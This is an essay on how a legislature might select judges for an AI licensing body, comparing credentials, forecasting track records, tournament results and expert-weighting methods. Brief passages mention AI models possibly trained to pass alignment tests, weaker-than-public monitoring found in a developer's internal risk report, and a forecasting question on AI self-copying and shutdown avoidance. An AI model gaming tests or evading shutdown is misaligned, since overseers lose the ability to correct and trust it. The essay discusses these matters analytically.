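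Researchers who study loss of control of AI do not yet regard their methods as settled. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks "nascent" is a generous word for the science. She says companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. A credential in AI safety can show that someone knows the debate and can run a careful experiment, but not that they have mastered a reliable way to estimate the risk, because nobody has established one. Reserving seats for each field would avoid favouring one field outright, but whoever decided how many seats each field got could settle a close vote in advance.

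### Experts on the payroll

A novice can often find out about an expert's interests more easily than anything else. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The company-funded researchers need not have lied, since interests can distort an honest person's judgement too.

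Employees of AI companies have an interest in getting their employer's systems approved, but some, including staff at Anthropic, have warned about the risks. People usually find testimony more credible when it could hurt the speaker's employer, though saying that a product might end the world also makes it sound powerful. Experts outside the companies have interests too. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to attract money, which is harder for a novice to detect than one person's financial interest. A safety organisation whose donors fear catastrophe is under some pressure to exaggerate in this way.

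Industry panelists in LEAP did not make systematically different forecasts from everyone else, which a defender of credentials could cite. But only 20 of the 76 worked for the five leading AI companies on the project's list, and nobody asked them to rule on their own employer's request. The drug studies are a closer comparison because the sponsor wanted a particular answer. A better reply is that company researchers could explain their systems to the body without joining it or voting, as expert witnesses testify in court without sitting on the jury.

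Someone would still have to check what they said. Dario Amodei compares the outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to embed, such as METR, to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the comparison fails because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

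A law could give evaluators a right of access that no developer could revoke. The friendships are harder to deal with because the field is small, and a rule as strict as the one for accountants might exclude many of the people who understand these systems well enough to find a problem.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Even an independent expert with excellent credentials may not have seen the evidence that matters. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, but they found Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence.

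Jurkovic and colleagues had read Anthropic's internal report, and some of the examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally able researcher who read only the public version would probably have been too confident in the monitoring, and a degree would not have corrected that. Even METR's reviewers saw only what Anthropic had put in the internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, though it did neither.

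Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much wider access. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold meant as an early warning. Anthropic could again remove non-public information, but this time METR had the right to disclose whether the company had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing.

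That right partly addresses the problem of withheld evidence. METR had attached a similar statement to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a trial assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Readers of such a statement still can't check the withheld evidence, but they learn whether it matters to the conclusion. The licensing body could go further if the law let its members see all the evidence.

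Citizens would still have to take the members' word for it, so they would face the novice's problem again, with the members as the experts. Cotra wants evidence about risk to be transparent, because she thinks nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Security and trade secrets would limit what developers could publish. But the more they had to publish, the less it would matter who was chosen to read the evidence in private, since researchers anywhere could look for mistakes.

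### What the experts got wrong

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. He imagines someone in 2000 predicting an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 can't tell whether the prediction is right, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can check by looking up. If someone makes many predictions like this and they keep coming true, novices can infer that the predictor knows something they don't, and can give some credence to the people the predictor trains or recommends.

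Nobody can build such a record on AI catastrophe itself, but experts make other predictions about AI that novices can check later. In late 2025, LEAP asked experts to predict the best AI system's score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, a result the experts had expected to take about five years. The problems change over time, however, so later scores could have been lower.

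In spring 2026, the median expert in a survey predicted that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts surveyed had some of the best credentials in the field. A legislature looking for the few who had foreseen such progress would have had to check their past forecasts, because it would have learned very little from their degrees and job titles.

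## Can forecasting records show whom to trust on AI catastrophe?

A legislature that wanted to choose people by their past forecasts would need a way to score those forecasts and some reason to think that people who score well on ordinary questions are better judges of catastrophe. Forecasting researchers have a good scoring method, but the largest study to look for a link between people's scores and their views on catastrophe has so far found none.

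### How to score a forecast

The standard measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened, where 1 means that the event occurred and 0 that it did not. Lower scores are better. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that two groups had put on this in 2022. Superforecasters had said 2.3 per cent, which scores (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and domain experts had said 8.6 per cent, which scores (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

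One bad score is weak evidence against a forecaster, since events that deserve a probability of 2.3 per cent should still happen about once in 43 times. Checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur, takes many forecasts. A well-calibrated forecaster can also be of little use. If it rains on 30 per cent of days in a town, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

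The Brier score rewards forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones as well as for calibration, and it gives them no reason to exaggerate. If an event's true chance is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the average score over many such events is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The forecaster cannot change *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the forecaster does best by stating an honest estimate.

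When an event is rare, though, a large forecasting error may barely worsen the average score. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 3 per cent and a forecaster says 0.38 per cent. That estimate is about an eighth of the true chance, but the error adds only about 0.0007 to the average score. Saying 60 per cent when the truth is 50 adds 0.01, about 15 times as much. The error about the disaster would matter far more in the training decision, because Anna, who refuses permission when the risk is above 1 per cent, would refuse at 3 per cent and approve at 0.38.

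Forecasting scores can be used to identify skilled people when there are plenty of ordinary questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of online volunteers to answer questions set by a US intelligence research agency. Each year the team named the top 2 per cent "superforecasters", according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Most of the questions were about the next year or two, on topics such as foreign elections or the price of gold.

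Luck matters a good deal when a forecasting tournament has few questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that a forecaster whose probabilities contain a lot of random error would beat a perfect forecaster 24 per cent of the time in a 50-question tournament.

### A tournament on existential risk

Some forecasting researchers doubted from the start that ordinary tournaments could handle questions about human extinction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, according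 to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *#200*). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, so that each group had to answer the other's arguments. In the fourth, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their reasoning over the four stages.

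Karger gave these figures for the year 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Asteroids or other non-human causes lead to extinction | 0.004% | almost the same |

The last row suggests that the experts were not simply gloomier about everything. Scientists can use millions of years of evidence to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and given that evidence the two groups agreed. They disagreed by a factor of about eight on AI, for which there is no such record.

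Four months of argument barely changed this. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because they ran little risk of an embarrassing score on distant questions. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were. The superforecasters didn't risk an embarrassing score on their forecasts for 2100 either, so the same explanation could apply to them.

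Some participants blamed the format. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled that most teammates were anonymous usernames, that people wrote their notes in haste, and that replies took more than a week. But the results of a smaller project in April and May 2023 make that explanation much weaker. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard.

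The figures also depend on who took part. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a serious threat. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participation could also have distorted the figures in the opposite direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them, and three superforecasters declined his invitation because they thought the experts were wrong. He warned against assuming the truth lies somewhere between the two groups.

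People may not even be able to express such small probabilities reliably. Members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought the tournament's participants would be less affected, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the gap between 0.38 and 3 per cent is only about eightfold, so a much smaller effect could still account for it.

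### The first 38 results

By mid-2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table has the probabilities they gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the Olympiad, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports them:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
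| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts look clearly better on these four questions, but the superforecasters came closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts had expected faster technological change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

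Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A legislature could not have used this record to choose between superforecasters and experts, but it could have used it to prefer either group to a sample of educated members of the public. The public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is roughly the gap between an average performer and someone in the bottom 3 per cent.

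The institute also tested two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and another that continues the current trend, and individual participants failed to beat either of them. This weakens the case for choosing people by their records, even if those records separate people who know how to forecast from people who don't. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts no change would also have a perfect record on human extinction for as long as humans survived. Scores from years without a catastrophe therefore reward people for expecting more such years, but the licensing body needs to know when that expectation will fail.

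Combining forecasts helped more than picking individuals. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule. This is a reason to appoint a panel and use its median. But on human extinction from AI, the median depends heavily on who is on the panel: it would have been 0.38 per cent for a panel of superforecasters and 3 per cent for a panel of AI experts.

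The most important result for choosing judges of catastrophe compares short-run accuracy with long-run beliefs. The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' beliefs about risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these beliefs were all close to zero. A legislature that appointed only the most accurate quarter would have had no reason to expect a panel more or less worried than the participants as a whole.

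A null result from 38 questions does not rule out a link. Luck affects everyone's score, and random error in a measure of skill weakens its correlation with anything else. The questions were also not independent, because AI's rapid improvement determined the answers to several of them. But Karger had predicted an unclear result before the results came in. He told Rodriguez and Harris that the third of participants most worried about AI and the least worried third made nearly the same short-run forecasts. Their scores would therefore be similar too, whatever they believed about 2100.

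The two groups in the tournament did disagree about slower and larger changes. Experts gave a 25 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 or 3 per cent. Benchmark scores provide very little evidence about how society will respond to AI, and Karger thinks people who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about that response, for example about whether regulators will step in.

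### Who expected fast progress?

Since the tournament, other people have made shorter-term forecasts about AI. In the AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast how AI would change during 2025, and the research organisation Epoch AI analysed the results. The typical participant was early in a career in AI and expected rapid progress. Half of the participants thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

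The forecasters predicted benchmark results fairly well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the best system scored 40.7 per cent. They were much less accurate about real-world developments. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise, from "medium" to "high", its rating of the danger that its models could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. OpenAI did raise it. These errors are more worrying than those on benchmarks because a catastrophe would be a real-world event.

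Participants could also give a range they were 80 per cent sure would contain the answer. If they were well calibrated, about 80 per cent of these ranges should contain it, but only 57.7 per cent of the ranges for revenue did. On two of the benchmarks the share was about 87 per cent, which suggests the ranges were slightly too wide. These shares are a crude test of calibration, because everyone who answered a question was judged against the same outcome, and one surprising year could make a careful group look overconfident.

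Epoch AI then compared people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 with people who expected it later. The first group averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions and the second +0.059, a difference well within chance. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The people with short timelines had forecast faster progress but were about as accurate. Someone can also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think machines are decades from replacing workers, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what workers do. The survey is even weaker evidence about who is right on catastrophe, since so few participants were unworried about it.

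Over the following year, people who expected fast progress made better forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. When they said something would happen within six months, it tended to take six to 18 months.

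Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did, but he still underestimated it. He predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94 per cent by September. In a survey at the end of 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027, so his forecast would have a Brier score of about 0.86 if the solution is confirmed.

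A legislature that followed these results strictly would give seats on the licensing body to the heads of the companies that apply to it. Their record is a reason to take them seriously on how soon a capability will arrive, but a much weaker reason to trust them on whether the safeguards will hold, which Todd did not score. The 18 months he studied also unusually favored anyone who expected fast progress. He explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would keep to the faster trend that had begun in 2024, and that he often made forecasts between that trend and the slower one. Company leaders predicted the faster trend, which would have earned them poor scores in a slow period, and they have a commercial reason to sound confident whichever trend is right.

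A rule that gave seats to whoever scored best would also have to deal with AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier, the professionals' lead was about 20 points. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that researchers still need to learn how this success fades as questions become less like the usual ones. AI systems therefore have the same gap in their record as superforecasters, and a system might well have to judge a request from the developer that built it.

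### Better questions

These records would be more useful if the questions drew different forecasts from people who disagree about catastrophe. Morris, who reviewed the tournament's lessons with the Forecasting Research Institute, concluded that some of its short-run questions had not done so. If worried and unworried people make the same forecast for 2030, the outcome cannot show which of them is right about 2100.

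Participants in the 2023 project spent much of their time looking for questions whose answers would do more to narrow the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics put the chance of this at about 1 per cent, but said that such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Without one, the worried group would lower its estimate somewhat. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that one of the top questions should close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two sides, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

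A more systematic search might find better questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. But any search has limits. If one question could settle most of the dispute, the two sides would probably already disagree strongly about its answer, and the tournament found few short-run questions on which they disagreed that much.

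More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.91) if he has not. Other questions cover the share of people in work in rich countries and the share of the American economy that comes from software. These are closer to the changes in society that the two groups disagree about.

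The institute will also be able to use the 2030 results to check whether people who were accurate over three years are still accurate over eight, and whether those who do well over eight years hold different views about extinction. A positive answer would be the first real evidence for choosing judges of catastrophe by their scores. Choosing them this way would still mean assuming that accuracy over eight years carries over to 78, and that skill at predicting familiar kinds of events extends to an unprecedented one.

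The most relevant forecasts for the licensing body would be about the effects of policies. Morris recommends asking how likely an event is if society takes a given course, instead of just how likely it is. A candidate for the body could estimate the chance of a serious incident if a training run goes ahead, and the chance if it doesn't. But the run will either go ahead or not, so nobody could score both forecasts. Candidates would need to make such forecasts about many smaller decisions before their scores meant much. Some methods score people before the outcomes are known, but they measure something other than accuracy.

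### Why waiting does not settle it

Safe years are weak evidence about a rare risk, so it would take a long time to learn from them whether the tournament's superforecasters or its experts were closer on extinction from AI. Suppose the yearly risk is constant over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. If the total risk is *P*, the chance of surviving the first ten years is (1 − *P*)^(10/78), which is 0.9995 with the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent and 0.9961 with the experts' 3 per cent. The ratio is about 1.003, so an observer who at first gave each estimate an equal chance of being the better one would, after ten safe years, put the superforecasters' chance at only 50.1 per cent.

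If humanity reached 2100 safely, the ratio would be 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03, and the observer would give the superforecasters a 50.7 per cent chance of being right. At the same yearly risks, it would take about 8,800 years without a catastrophe to favour the superforecasters by 20 to 1.

Most people who worry about AI expect the risk to be concentrated in the years around the arrival of systems far more capable than people. That would affect when the evidence came in, but reaching 2100 could still favour the sceptics by no more than 1.03 to 1, because both groups gave survival a high probability from the beginning. Safe decades count for more against people with higher estimates. If the worried group in the 2023 project had put the risk at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent, reaching 2100 would favour the sceptics by 0.9988 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.25 to 1, which is still weak evidence.

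Extinction would be much stronger evidence, favouring the experts by 3 ÷ 0.38, or about 8 to 1, but nobody would survive to use it. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would favour them by 12 ÷ 2, or 6 to 1, but it would come long after the licensing body had ruled on the developer's request.

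## Can good judgement be tested before the outcomes are known?

The Good Judgment Project ranked its forecasters at the end of seasons that lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions, according to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023). A legislature filling a licensing body may not want to wait that long, and it could never wait long enough to score forecasts of catastrophe. Researchers have therefore tried scoring other things, such as how people reason or how well they predict one another. Each of these scores must still be linked to good judgement about catastrophe before it can justify giving anyone a seat.

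### A test that takes an hour

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. One task checks for denominator neglect, the tendency to treat 9 in 100 as a better chance than 1 in 10 because 9 is bigger than 1. Another checks whether people revise probabilities correctly when they get new evidence, as people often revise too little. Suppose one bag holds 70 per cent red chips and another holds 30 per cent, and someone picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws a red chip. The chance that they picked the mostly red bag is 70 per cent. If they put the chip back and draw red again from the same bag, it rises to about 84 per cent.

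*Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, describes a project that asked people to forecast future quantities. For each question, they gave five numbers in increasing order, which together show how likely they thought different outcomes were. The researchers tried their tasks on 170 people in a pilot and then on 1,194 others, who each answered 36 forecasting questions.

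Himmelstein and colleagues report that the test explains 75 per cent of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. This figure describes differences between forecasters and does not mean that people who do well on the test are right three-quarters of the time. Accuracy was measured on ordinary questions whose answers arrive fairly soon.

Part of the test's success comes from its forecasting questions. Telling the Future, a newsletter by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, gives lower figures, with the whole test explaining more than 60 per cent of the variance and the reasoning tasks alone about 40 per cent. It adds that the forecasting questions take a month or more to resolve. A legislature that wanted results on the day would have to rely on the reasoning tasks.

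Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, looked for the quickest way to use those tasks. The full set took 103 minutes in the pilot, and scores on it had a correlation of 0.7 with forecasting accuracy. For a 17-minute selection, the correlation was 0.61. Their adaptive procedure starts everyone on the task that is most informative about an average person and estimates their ability from the result. It then picks the remaining task that should narrow that estimate most, and repeats. Applied to the pilot data, the procedure would have given most people the tasks in nearly the same order, and the correlation levelled off after about an hour of testing.

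The tasks were better at distinguishing weak forecasters from average ones than at finding the best. That suits Brennan's competence principle, which only rules people out, but a high pass mark would wrongly exclude many good forecasters. A pass mark at the 75th percentile of the Forecasting Proficiency Test would have rejected a third of known superforecasters. Candidates for a powerful seat would also practise for the test, whereas the volunteers in these studies had little reason to.

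The score would carry over to AI catastrophe only if the abilities behind it mattered in the same way there. Some of them probably do, since someone who thinks 9 in 100 is more than 1 in 10 will struggle with any small probability. But the examiner tells people how many red chips are in each bag, and nobody can give them the equivalent numbers for superintelligence. LeCun starts from spam filters and Yampolskiy from perpetual motion machines, and a test of how well people revise probabilities can't show which of them chose the better starting point. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about risk by 2100, so even a test that predicted that accuracy perfectly would have passed people on both sides.

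### Predicting the other forecasters

Another approach needs no outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into two separate groups, and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions win larger prizes, which the organiser can calculate the next day, even if the question is about 2100.

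Karger and colleagues reason that if forecasters are rewarded only for matching each other's answers, and each expects the others to research a question carefully, the best way to predict those answers is to research it carefully too. But they could also all answer zero without doing any research, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that this is no longer true if everyone knows that at least one person will do the research, and believes that anyone who does it will reach the same answer. That belief is fairly reasonable for next month's oil price, but less so for extinction from AI, where superforecasters and experts remained about eightfold apart after four months on the question.

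Their model also describes what a forecaster will report. Let *t* be the forecaster's honest estimate, *m* the average they expect from the others, α how much they care about the truth and π how much the prize matters. Their best report is

(α*t* + π*m*) ÷ (α + π)

If they expect the others' evidence to point to the same answer on average, then *m* equals *t* and they report honestly. But suppose someone thinks the risk is 10 per cent, expects the others to average 0.5 per cent, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. That person would report (10 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 4, or about 2.9 per cent.

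Secret evidence causes a similar problem, since using it moves a forecaster's answer away from the answers of people who have not seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as the remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 per cent chance of finding the same information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5 per cent. But nobody can find a developer's confidential test results by searching harder, so an evaluator who had read them would do better in this contest by ignoring them.

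To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast figures such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices for 30 June. They randomly assigned people to compete for prizes for accuracy, to compete for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, or to enter a prize draw in which accuracy did not matter. The median error score (lower is better) was −0.53 in the accuracy group, −0.52 in the matching group and −0.34 in the prize-draw group. On a second measure, which used people's whole range of forecasts, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group but better than the prize-draw group.

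This is good evidence that a prize for matching skilled forecasters makes people try harder to be accurate. But a legislature would need to know whether the people who best predict others' forecasts are also the best forecasters, and this is not evidence that they are. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, mentions evidence that the two skills are correlated on short-range questions, but thinks it unclear whether that holds for long-range ones.

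The method can at least score forecasts about policies. Karger and colleagues had two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters each predict the other team's estimates of American COVID-19 deaths with and without 13 policies or bundles of policies. Candidates for the licensing body could similarly forecast what would happen if a training run went ahead and what would happen if it didn't, and both forecasts could be scored whether or not it went ahead.

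The organisers of the 2022 tournament used this kind of scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Among both superforecasters and experts, the people who predicted others best tended to be less worried. Hadshar gives the median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100:

| Group | Everyone | Best fifth at predicting others |
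|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% (16 people) |
| Domain experts | 3% | 0.24% (5 people) |

A legislature that trusted this score would greatly lower its estimate of the risk. Anna, who refuses permission above 1 per cent, would refuse if she used the experts' overall median but approve if she used the median of the best five, which is a small group to rely on. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters and experts predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts with one another. Anyone who assumes that other people roughly share their views will score well if their own estimate is near the median and badly if it is 20 per cent, whatever the true risk.

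Peer prediction scores people on how well they predict others' forecasts, so it can identify good judges of catastrophe only if those forecasts are roughly right. It cannot detect a mistake that everyone shares, and both groups in the tournament had badly underestimated AI's progress. In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommended treating such scores cautiously, as imperfect proxies for accuracy.

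### Questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's classical model scores experts against facts that the organiser knows and the experts do not. Risk analysts have used it in fields such as nuclear safety and volcanology, where the worst events are rare. The organiser writes seed questions, often about ten, in the experts' own field. For each question, an expert gives three figures, which they think the answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below.

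If an expert is well calibrated, about 5 per cent of the true answers should fall below the low figure, 45 per cent between the low and middle figures, 45 per cent between the middle and high figures, and 5 per cent above the high figure. To compare these expected shares (*p*) with the actual shares (*s*), the organiser adds up *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four bands and multiplies the total by twice the number of questions. The organiser then uses a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to convert the result into a calibration score, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

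A separate informativeness score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrow compared with an even spread over all the plausible values. The expert's weight is

calibration × informativeness, if calibration is above a cutoff, and zero otherwise

The organiser scales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them to average the experts' answers to the questions that matter. Here is an invented example with ten seed questions and a cutoff of 0.05:

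| Expert | Answers in each band | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 52% |
| Moderate | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 48% |
| Bold | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0 |

The bold expert gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten answers fell outside them when only one should have. Even without a cutoff, this expert's weight would have been under 1 per cent, because one expert's calibration score can be hundreds of times another's, while informativeness scores rarely differ more than a few-fold. If the cautious expert gives a 5 per cent chance that a safeguard will fail and the moderate expert gives 1 per cent, the combined estimate is 0.52 × 5 + 0.48 × 1, or about 3.1 per cent.

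Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, checked whether these weights work on questions not used to set them. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, they set the weights with 80 per cent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination scored higher than a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by informativeness. It scored higher because its ranges were much narrower, although it was less well calibrated than the simple average on the new questions.

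Robert Clemen had been more sceptical in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). He left out one seed question at a time from earlier studies and found no clear advantage for the weights. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against the weights, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight for the test on that question. This is a good reply, and the later results support it. Those results are less reassuring for a body that licenses AI, which might well prefer a wide range that includes the true value to a narrow one that misses it.

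An organiser could write seed questions about AI that are closer to the training decision than election forecasts are. For example, experts who haven't seen the unpublished results could estimate how often testers got past an existing model's safeguards. Their scores would be a guide to their judgement about catastrophe only if experts who know the limits of their knowledge about current models also know those limits for a far more capable one. That model's safeguards might fail for reasons that never came up in the earlier tests.

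Ten seed questions are also a very weak test of how well an expert judges small probabilities. Suppose an expert gives each of a series of possible failures a 0.38 per cent chance when the true chance is 3 per cent. If the failures are independent, there is a 74 per cent chance that none will occur in ten cases, and the expert's error would not show. It would take about 100 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

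### When a machine has the best score

AI systems can now compete for the highest forecasting scores. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters on questions about economic data, conflicts and events traded on prediction markets. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from a company called Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

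"Statistically indistinguishable" is weak evidence of equal accuracy. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would be quite likely by chance. A small real difference could produce the same result. The Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledged that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

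Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems were being compared with people who had stopped forecasting two years earlier. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone, with little chance to revise their forecasts, although research shows that they do better in teams. The company had earlier complained in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that some models copy prediction-market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. Copying prices in this way would score very well under peer prediction.

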